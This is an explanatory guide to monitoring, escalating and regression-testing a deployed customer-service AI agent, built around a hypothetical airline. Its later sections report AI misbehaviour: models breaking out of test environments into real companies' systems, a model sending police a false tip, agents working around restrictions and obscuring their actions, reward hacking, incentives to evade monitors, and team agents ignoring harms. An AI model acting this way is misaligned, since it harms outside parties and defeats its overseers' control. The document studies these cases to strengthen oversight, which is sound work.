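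An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate however often the team checks the results. The team can build one as a bet that the failure rate has risen from 5% to 6.5%. It starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies its money by 1.3 after each failed session (0.065 / 0.05) and by 0.984 after each successful one (0.935 / 0.95). If the true rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.3 + 0.95 × 0.984 = 1, so the bet is fair.

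In a fair game, the chance that one dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The team can therefore check its winnings after every session indefinitely and raise an alarm at $20, with a total false alarm chance of at most 5%. If the rate is 6.5% from the start, the money typically grows by about 54% a day and reaches $20 in about a week.

This simple version is very slow to detect a change that comes late. While the failure rate stays at 5%, the money typically shrinks by a third each day. After 30 normal days almost nothing is left, and once the rate rises, it takes about four weeks just to get back to one dollar.

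The CUSUM is nearly the same bet but avoids this problem. Each day, the logarithm of the money changes by 0.278 × (failures − 11.4), which is the CUSUM's daily step in different units. Because S cannot fall below zero, the team in effect gets a new dollar whenever it has lost money. But each new dollar is another chance to win by luck, so the CUSUM is certain to give a false alarm eventually, and the team can choose only how rare false alarms are.

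Newer methods restart the bet while keeping some guarantee about false alarms. In *What Changed?* (2026), a study of changing data streams in general, an anytime-valid test gave no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. Its guarantee covers only the period up to the next alarm, after which the test starts again with a new baseline. A team that wants to limit false alarms over the agent's whole life has to divide its 5% false-alarm allowance among the restarts. Farran's own test detected changes about as well as the strongest competing tests, but it took much longer when a change affected only part of the data.

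### Telling a changed grader from a changed agent

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) rescored old material and applied a betting test to the results. The study used two collections of about 1,500 model-written texts with human ratings, one of answers to users and one of summaries. Li set aside 200 rated items as anchors. For every five new items, the current grader also rescored one random anchor, and Li used the test to check for changes in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the grader can move that gap.

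The study ran 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items for each condition. On streams in which nothing changed, repeating an ordinary significance test on the latest results, a common practice, gave a false alarm 75% of the time for answers and 67% for summaries. The betting test gave one about 3% of the time. A method related to the CUSUM, with a threshold set on separate unchanged streams, also kept false alarms low. But when Li replaced the grader with a real newer model, this method detected the change in only 8% of the streams of answers, while the betting test detected it in nearly all of them.

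That newer model scored items at most 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test typically needed about 500 items to detect the difference. A stricter grading prompt had a larger effect and made the product look worse. The method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the answers and in all runs on the summaries.

The checks on the grader have to be frequent enough to detect a change in it before the main monitor raises an alarm. When Li used only 50 anchors and rescored one for every 20 new items, the main monitor usually raised its alarm first. In 48 of 60 runs on the answers, the method then wrongly attributed a large artificial change in the grader to the product. An airline that rescores its old traces once a month could make the same mistake and roll back a good version.

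When the grader has changed, Li's method reports only that change, because the alarm for the product can no longer be trusted. People then have to judge whether the product has changed too. The study also used single texts, and Li created the declines in the product artificially by drawing on items with low scores.

### A disputed decline in ChatGPT

The best-known dispute about a model that changed without notice was about what the measure captured. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. As Chishti and colleagues recount, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Many users took this as proof that the model had got worse.

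Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that much of the apparent decline came from how performance was measured. The June version had begun to wrap its programs in formatting marks that stopped them from running, and the test did not check whether the code inside was correct. Another test asked whether numbers were prime, and in the first version of the study they all were. The March version nearly always answered yes and the June version nearly always answered no, so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a loss of ability.

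Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, and accept that a change in behaviour can still harm people who built their work around the old behaviour. If the airline's scaffold expects a refund command in a fixed format, a model that adds one friendly sentence before the command could stop every refund. The daily rerun would catch this, but the team needs to see format errors separately from wrong decisions because the two need different repairs.

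Chishti and colleagues found similar shifts in a small study of seven Claude models. They wrote 25 programming prompts and ran each three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable, but results varied on tasks that required a strict output format. One model wrapped its output in extra data, another wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and others changed how their programs reported errors. Most of these differences were between models with different names, so they show what an upgrade can break rather than what providers change without notice.

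The study reports a possible case of a silent change. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that the provider had changed something, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. Twenty runs on each day would have helped distinguish a change by the provider from ordinary variation between runs.

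### Faults that averages hide

Providers have confirmed that silent faults occur. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the servers that run its Claude models. On 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for very long inputs. On 25 August, a faulty setting made some servers occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Code deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next token.

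The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, a month after the fault began.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. The faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

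In the airline example, a fault that affects few sessions could easily go undetected. Suppose 0.8% of sessions go to a bad server and 35% of those fail instead of 5%. The overall failure rate rises by only 0.24 percentage points, or about one extra failure every two days among the 200 sessions graded each day. The daily average would then be 10.5 failures, below the CUSUM's reference of 11.5, so an alarm would occur only by chance. If 16% of sessions went to the bad server, the average would be almost 20 failures a day, and the alarm would sound within two or three days.

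Separate charts for each server, request type and group of customers can reveal a fault that the overall average dilutes. In Li's study, a monitor that tracked each topic and criterion separately detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a monitor that pooled all topics missed it however many items it graded. But more charts mean more false alarms, so each needs a higher alarm level. Repeat customers are also worth charting separately, because once Anthropic's routing had sent a person's request to the wrong server, it tended to send their later requests there too.

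Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Even so, users noticed the Claude Code faults of spring 2026 before Anthropic did. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, made the memory bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic says it took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

Other measures might have shown the change earlier. Anthropic believes that the memory bug also made sessions use up customers' allowances faster, which could show up in a chart of cost per session. InfoQ (2026) reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her analysis, but the order of tool calls is easy to chart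 and needs no grader.

Sometimes an investigation finds several small faults but no main cause, as *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports. In October 2025, after complaints about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a team there spent a week testing possible explanations. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Rerunning tests on old and new releases ruled out the recent prompt changes as a cause. Meanwhile, users had been connecting more tools to the agent, and OpenAI's tests favoured simple setups, so part of the decline may have come from how people used it.

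The team made the most progress with a feedback command that linked each complaint to the exact hardware that had handled the conversation. The team also moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as customers. An airline can make a similar link by attaching the trace and version stamp to every complaint.

### Daily reruns of 35 agents

In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) tested daily reruns at Yellow.ai, which provides customer service agents to businesses. They wrote an average of 52 test conversations for each of 35 agents and replayed them every day for three weeks with simulated tool responses. A model graded each conversation on points such as whether the agent had called the identity check first. Seven of the 735 daily runs, spread over four agents, had at least one failure, and the system revised the agent's prompt within a day.

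Chaitanya and Gundakaram attribute the seven failures to drift in the model, but chance could explain them just as well. The reruns covered about 38,000 conversations, so if each had a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing at random, seven or eight daily runs would contain a failure even if the model hadn't changed. GPT-4.1 was also both the agent and the grader, so a grading error would look like an error by the agent. The study's "99% production reliability" is the share of test runs without a failure and doesn't measure how many customers the agents served well.

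The airline can easily avoid this confusion by rerunning a failed fixed task 20 times before changing anything. If all 20 runs pass, the task probably failed by chance or has always had a small failure rate. The agent's performance has changed if a task it had passed for months now fails in 12 of the 20 runs. Revising the prompt after every isolated failure would create new versions of an agent that was working normally, and each version would need its own baseline.

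The reruns showed that daily testing of many agents is practical. At $0.20 a session, the airline could rerun all 500 of its tasks for $100 a day.

### Change within one long session

An agent can also get worse during a single conversation. The text the model receives at each step, called the context, grows with every message and tool result, so the instructions become a smaller part of it. When the context is nearly full, many scaffolds use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. The agent then loses any detail that the summary omits, such as a customer's failed identity check.

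OpenAI's tests of Codex confirmed that performance fell with more compactions in a session. One cause was that later summaries summarised earlier ones, and the team changed this. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) cites several 2026 papers on rules and safety constraints that disappear during compaction.

Losses from compaction can look like a change in the agent over time. Tibo notes that a growing share of Codex sessions used compaction. Suppose 4% of the airline's sessions without compaction fail, and 14% of those with it. If the share of sessions with compaction grows from 10% to 25%, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to 6.5%, though no part of the agent has changed. A fixed task set made up of short conversations would not reveal this rise, so the set needs some long ones.

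Detecting the decline during a conversation is much harder. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied CUSUM-type detectors to long dialogues, some with a planned change and some without. The dialogues without a planned change got worse anyway, starting at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline. For one measure, no alarm threshold kept false alarms to 5% in most setups. The other measures caught at most 11% of the planned changes within 33 turns.

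In another test without this background decline, the detector needed 40 turns before it could raise an alarm, but most of the airline's chats end within 15 messages. For the main measure, alarm levels set on one model also did not work for other models.

Hafez and colleagues propose a measure that needs no labels or healthy baseline, based on how much each message helps predict the next. When they swapped messages for others from the same conversation, the measure fell by 87% to 92%, so it responds to broken links between messages. They have not yet tested whether it detects real faults, and they report no false-alarm rate or detection delay.

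The airline can learn more by comparing sessions, for example by charting the failure rate at the twentieth message from month to month. Comparing the twentieth message with the third would be misleading, because easy requests are finished by the twentieth and only difficult ones remain. To measure the effect of length, the team can place the same refund request at the start of one test conversation and after 40 messages about seats and baggage in another. If the agent checks identity in 200 of 200 short conversations but only 188 of 200 long ones, the length is the likely cause. The team could then have the scaffold insert the identity rule again after every compaction, or block the refund tool until an identity check is recorded.

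## From alert to action: how failures are escalated

Escalation means passing a suspected failure to a person or system with the authority to act. The airline's team should decide in advance who or what that is. Otherwise, an engineer who gets an alarm at three in the morning may not know whom to call and may leave the agent running until the office opens.

### From the alert to a closed case

Suppose a program checks the payment provider's records every ten minutes and at 14:00 finds two refunds of $140 on one booking. It alerts the engineer on call and attaches the trace and the agent's version stamp.

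The engineer starts with triage, a quick check of whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. The trace shows that the refund tool timed out and the agent sent the command again. A search for the same pattern finds 11 more cases since noon. The engineer doesn't yet know why the provider is slow, but that can wait, because the failure is clearly real and still costing money.

The engineer then gives the case a severity level, which determines who hears about it, how fast they must respond and what they may stop. The case also needs an owner, one named person who is responsible for it even if others do most of the work. An owner who goes off shift before the case closes hands it to another named person, who confirms taking it.

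Containment means limiting the harm before the cause is known. The engineer could pause a single session (the narrowest option), withdraw one tool, roll back to the previous version or stop the whole service. Pausing sessions would not help here, because each ends within minutes. A rollback might not help either, since the old version may retry refunds in the same way. Withdrawing the refund tool is sure to work, and the agent can still answer questions and change bookings. If the agent normally handles 600 refund sessions a day, staff would have to take on about 25 an hour.

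The engineer should withdraw the tool in the scaffold's code. A new line in the prompt telling the agent not to issue refunds is quicker to write, but the agent may not always follow it. A prompt change can still be a stopgap when the proper fix is slow. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt the night it recognised the sycophancy problem, while returning to the previous version took about 24 hours.

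Next, the owner notifies the people affected. Twelve customers have $140 too much, and the agent gave them the wrong total. They can wait a day for an explanation, but a customer whose booking a stranger has opened should hear within hours, because the customer may want to change travel plans.

The owner closes the case when it meets conditions the team wrote down at the start. For the duplicate refunds, the team might require a test that reproduces the fault, a repaired agent that passes the same test, and a week of payment records with no new duplicates. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large-scale version of this. In spring 2026 the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its normal job.

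### Severity levels for the airline

A severity table lets the engineer on call act without a meeting. The airline might use this one.

| Level | Example | A person responds within | Who hears about it | Who may stop what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger opens a customer's booking | 15 minutes, day or night | On-call engineer, security team, duty manager | The on-call engineer may stop the whole service |
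| 2 | Duplicate refunds, or a refund above $200 without a human | 1 hour, day or night | On-call engineer, accounts department | The on-call engineer may withdraw a tool or roll back the version |
| 3 | A promise that the fare rules do not support | 1 working day | The agent's product manager, customer service | The product manager may roll back the version |
| 4 | A correct decision with a confusing explanation | 1 week | The prompt writers | Nobody; the repair goes into the next release |

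The response times are based on how much harm can build up before someone responds. The agent handles about 417 sessions an hour. If a faulty version skips the identity check in 1% of them, it exposes about one booking every 15 minutes, or 50 over a 12-hour night.

A failure can move to a more serious level if it happens often. A single false promise is level 3, but 20 in the day after a release suggest that the new version makes them routinely, so the case should move to level 2.

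The on-call engineer should not need permission to stop the service at level 1. If the alarm is false, about 417 customers will have to wait for a human during each hour the service is stopped. That is annoying and expensive, but the airline can recover from it, whereas it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's travel plans to a stranger. A second person should agree before the agent is restarted, because the engineer who has just found a repair may be too confident in it.

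Engineers will hesitate to use this authority if managers criticise them after a false alarm. The team should therefore review unnecessary stops the same way as late ones, by asking what information the engineer had at the time.

### Hand-offs by the agent and escalation by the monitor

The airline's agent can also hand a conversation to a human, which is different from escalation. In a hand-off, the agent decides that the customer's request is beyond its authority and transfers the conversation to customer service. This is the correct behavior for every $260 refund. Escalation starts outside the agent, when a grader, a rule or a chart suggests that the agent itself has misbehaved, and the case goes to people who can change or stop the agent.

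The two need separate queues and counts. If both go to customer service, an employee may give the customer the correct refund and close the case, and no engineer will learn that the agent first paid the wrong amount.

A team also can't rely on a failing agent to report itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was a real company, but it didn't stop for that reason in any of them. In another case, a newer research model concluded that its target was real and ended its attack. It would be reasonable to give an agent a tool for reporting problems and to read its reports. But three models in uncontrolled conditions are weak evidence of how often an agent would use such a tool,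 so the monitor has to work even if the agent never reports anything.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on its system for monitoring the coding agents its staff use. A model reads each agent's full record, including its reasoning and tool calls, and assigns a severity to anything suspicious. The system covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and most of the rest comes from unusual or local setups. The more severe cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

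According to IT Brief UK, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories in its first five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI passed them to its safety oversight and security incident teams. Many of these conversations came from staff testing the monitor. The genuine cases OpenAI has described mostly involved agents working around restrictions to finish a task, sometimes in ways that made their actions harder to see. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming.

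A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to read each one carefully. If the total was 20 million trajectories, the monitor raised a moderate alert for about one in 20,000 of them. At the same rate, the airline would get one alert every two days.

The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 20 million trajectories would put the true rate below about one in seven million, but only if the monitor recognises such cases when they occur. Testing the monitor on staged mistakes cannot establish that it does.

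The figures also apply only to the work that the monitor covers. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those models were taking a test, not writing code for staff. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap. Its monitoring already covered internal coding agents but missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most evaluations, it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

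### Two slow detections at Anthropic

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a tip form. The instructions told the model never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

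Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. It then shut down the automated process responsible and added a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, but a note in the company's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

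By the police's account, Anthropic notified them 81 days after the tip. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip for the first 72 of those days, so faster triage could have saved at most nine. Complaints from the police could not have alerted Anthropic sooner, because they did not know about the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that they learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator.

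Anthropic published its account on 9 October, together with other cases in which its models had acted on real websites. It judged that all of them had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins during its security tests. That describes what happened fairly, but the impact was minimal partly because of the police department's spam filter. The airline should rank a failure by the harm it could plausibly have caused, because a ranking based only on the damage done would give the lowest level to a case where a stranger opened a booking and happened not to use the information.

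To contain the problem, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably detect such behaviour.

The July review of security tests moved much faster once it began. Anthropic started reading old transcripts on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. That day it found signs that Claude may have reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations before it knew whether any outsider had been harmed.

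| | Break-ins during security tests | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest case then known | April | 18 July |
| Anthropic identified it | 24 July | 28 September |
| Anthropic contacted those affected | 27 July | 7 or 8 October |
| Anthropic published an account | 30 July | 9 October |

The response took a week, after up to about three months in which nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case that went unnoticed for longer, from January until staff found it in August. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either.

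An automatic check did contain one of the incidents quickly. A model had published harmful code to a public software registry, and the registry's own security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run the code.

### Checks that act before the agent does

A session with the airline's agent lasts about two minutes, so even if a person responds to an alert within 30 minutes, which is quick by most standards, the refund has long since gone out. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a faster version of OpenAI's monitor could eventually check actions before agents take them.

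After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to monitor its own tests for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run a similar monitor and give it a written statement of what the exercise allows.

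Blocking makes false alarms more harmful, because each one interrupts legitimate work. If the airline checked only the 1,000 or so daily sessions in which the agent is about to make a change, a check with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly stop about ten of them. Those customers would go to a human, who could finish the job in a few minutes.

If a model still in training loses its reward whenever a blocking check catches it, the model may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier for use in training so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

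### Too many alerts, and real ones dismissed

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many false alarms that they stop taking alerts seriously. The grader for false promises in an earlier example flags 109 of the airline's sessions a day, but only nine of them contain a false promise. Reading all 109 takes almost 11 hours at six minutes each. A reviewer who has just cleared 12 harmless sessions will probably read the thirteenth less carefully. If reviewers wrongly dismiss two of the nine real cases, the airline catches seven of the day's ten violations, even though its grader has a sensitivity of 90%.

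Anthropic trains its Claude models partly in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. Some environments have flaws that let a model score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic explained in August 2026 that automated monitors looked for such environments, but a person had to decide each case. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and problems were beginning to appear faster than it could filter or fix them.

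In some cases, human reviewers wrongly dismissed the monitor's flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how often this happened. It suspects that these flaws contributed to the incidents in its security tests, though it does not consider them the only cause.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments used in production for about a month, which stopped new problems from coming in. During the freeze, it rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. It returned these environments to use only after they were fixed. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag.

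The airline could require a reviewer who dismisses a flag to give a reason that someone else can check, such as the fare rule that supports the agent's promise. This takes longer than clicking "false alarm", so the team also has to reduce the number of alerts. A second grader that catches 95% of real violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable sessions would cut the 109 flags to about 14 (nine real violations and five false alarms), if its errors were independent of the first grader's. The team can also group related alerts. When the payment provider fails, 50 sessions may break the same rule within an hour, and the engineer needs to receive them as one case with 50 traces attached.

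The team can estimate how many real violations reviewers dismiss by having a second person reread a random sample of the dismissed flags. Suppose reviewers dismiss 700 flags a week, and the second person rereads 70 and finds one real violation. The best estimate is that reviewers dismissed ten real violations that week, but with only one in the sample, the true number could be anywhere from one to more than 50. A few weeks of samples would narrow that range. The team can also slip staged violations into the queue and count how many the reviewers recognise.

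### Failures that nobody owns

All four of Anthropic's security incidents happened in test environments built by an outside partner. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the partner's machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with the partner, and neither organisation knew about the connection until the July review. Both could have checked the connection before the tests and read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards, but each had some reason to assume that the other had done so.

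Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. It links this to blameless postmortems, which look for weaknesses in a process instead of a person to punish. This seems a sensible rule for shared systems. If two organisations each accept half of the responsibility, they may still leave some problems that neither handles, whereas having both perform the same check takes little extra effort.

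The airline has a boundary of this kind with its payment provider. Its engineers may believe that the provider ignores a repeated refund command, while the provider believes that the airline never sends one twice. Both beliefs are reasonable, but together they lead to the duplicate refunds. The airline should make one of its employees the owner of that boundary. Before each release, this person would send the same refund command twice in the provider's test system and count the refunds.

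### Teams of agents that ignore problems

Responsibility for reporting a problem can also be unclear when several agents share a task. An airline might replace its single agent with one that checks identity, another that works out the fare and a third that issues refunds. The fare agent may notice that the name on the booking doesn't match the customer's but not report it, because checking names is not its job.

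Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one of their tasks, a single agent or a team had to build a program to choose which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents could not meet both the safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and the business goal of keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The team was a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model as the single agent.

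Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but only one and five points for two less capable ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. How safely a model behaves alone, or even in one kind of team, therefore does not predict how safely it will behave in another team.

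Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people failing to help because others are present. They had a model read every transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The teams did all three less often. Team agents that did notice a problem were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher on safety than teams, but the difference fell to four points after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours. The link was much weaker on the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

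Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. The researchers had agents review each other's work, with and without special attention to safety, and gave them a group chat, which helped two of the models somewhat on the sepsis task. They also required any programmer with a safety concern to report it to the manager, but this ordinary escalation rule did not close the gap on the sepsis task. The agents may have seldom run the finished program, and so missed the problems they were supposed to report.

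In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and made one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of single agents. It was nearly as effective on the news task, except with Claude Opus 4.6, where a gap of eight points remained. The safety lead made the team test and repair more. The written requirements seem to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, but did not change how often the team tested or found problems.

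The study used only Claude models and deliberately set goals that could not all be met, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work. All the agents were cooperating on a legitimate task, but agents can influence one another in worse ways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that decided to continue a real cyberattack and justified this by citing what its peers were doing.

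For the airline's team of agents, the study suggests giving one agent the job of checking the entire session before any refund and the power to block the refund. The written requirements could be short: the identity check succeeded, the refund matches the fare rules, and the customer agreed to the amount. A rule in the scaffold can enforce the first requirement without relying on another agent to have checked it.

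### Reporting to authorities

Companies must also report some failures to a government office, by a deadline that depends on the kind of company and the kind of harm. The European Union's AI Act places the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

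The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, and the European Parliament and the member states supported moving the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring. A customer service agent is probably not high-risk in any case, but an agent that an airline used to select cabin crew would be.

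Article 55 of the Act sets separate rules for developers of the largest general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027 and has a shorter reporting deadline.

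The law most likely to affect the airline is an older one, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires a company to report a breach of personal data unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. A stranger who opens a customer's booking through the agent could trigger both duties.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
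|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 15 days for most serious harm; 10 after a death; 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
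| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours where feasible |

These deadlines run from the moment the company learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one. Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine or ten days after discovering it, which would have met a 15-day deadline even though 72 days had passed before the discovery. A company that monitors its agents poorly will have fewer incidents to report and can still meet every deadline. Article 72 does require monitoring, but only for high-risk systems.

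The definitions also leave out many failures. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from catastrophic risks, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. The false police tip does not seem to fit any of these. The break-ins during security tests probably don't either, since nobody was hurt and, according to Anthropic, Claude never tried to hide the evidence. The public may therefore learn of such cases only if a company chooses to publish them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told reporters that Anthropic's voluntary disclosure in October was encouraging but showed the need for independent verification.

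### Outside assessors

A week after that disclosure, Anthropic announced a partial answer in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company has begun to give a team of six from METR roughly the same access as its own employees who assess risk. The team has company laptops, office desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company compares the team to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks.

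METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but it may not reveal what it removed. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

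An outsider with this kind of access can read the flags that reviewers dismissed and ask why. Preparing for an outside reader can also help, since Anthropic found the January incident while gathering transcripts for METR. METR's earlier review was set to last eight weeks, with an option to extend, whereas resident assessors can follow a case from the first alert to its closure.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But assessors who work in the company's offices on its laptops depend on it for access, and a company that grants access voluntarily may also be able to withdraw it. Assessors also report after the event, so they can show that the airline's engineers ignored an alert about a stolen booking, but someone on duty that night still has to switch off the tool.

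## Turning failures into tests for the next version

After containing a failure, the airline's team still has to find the cause, fix it, and add the failure to its regression suite.

### One wrong refund, from trace to release

A customer cancels a $140 ticket. The airline charges a $50 cancellation fee, which it waives if it has moved the flight by two hours or more. It moved this flight by only 40 minutes, so the customer is due $90, but the AI agent refunds the full $140. An accounts clerk spots the error, and the on-call engineer has staff handle all refunds on rescheduled flights until the team fixes the agent.

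| Step | What the trace contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks to cancel and mentions the new departure time |
| 2 | The agent checks the customer's identity |
| 3 | It looks up the booking: $140 fare, flight moved by 40 minutes |
| 4 | It looks up the fare rules: $50 fee, waived for changes of two hours or more |
| 5 | It offers $140 "because we changed your flight" |
| 6 | The customer says yes |
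| 7 | It refunds $140 |
| 8 | It confirms the refund |

The team first reproduces the failure. It loads the booking and the fare rules as they stood that day into a test copy of the system, has a second model play the customer, and runs the faulty version 20 times. The agent refunds $140 in 14 runs and the correct $90 in the other six. If the team had run it only once, it would have had a 30% chance of seeing a correct refund and concluding that nothing was wrong.

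Next the team looks for the deciding step by restarting the run from different points. The agent refunds $140 all 20 times when the team keeps the $140 offer in step 5, and $90 all 20 times when the team changes the offer to $90. The refund command in step 7 paid out the money, but the agent had already made the mistake in step 5.

The agent had just read the correct rule, so the team checks what else could have led to the offer. It finds a sentence in the prompt: "Customers whose flights we have changed pay no cancellation fee." The sentence leaves out the two-hour limit. The team classifies the failure as a conflict between the prompt and the fare rules, so the prompt writers should fix it. With that classification, the team can also search old traces for waived fees on flights that moved by less than two hours.

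The team then writes the test before it changes the prompt. The test passes if the agent refunds $90 and tells the customer about the fee. The old version should fail it, and it does in 14 of 20 runs. A test that the old version always passed would not detect this fault. The team adds a second test, in which the flight moved by three hours and the correct refund is $140, because an agent that never waived the fee would otherwise look repaired.

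After the team restores the two-hour limit to the prompt, the agent passes the first test in all 20 runs. By the rule of three, this shows only that it now fails less than 15% of the time, and lowering that upper bound to 5% takes 60 runs without a failure. The team also reruns the whole suite, because the new wording could cause other errors, such as charging the fee when the airline has cancelled the flight.

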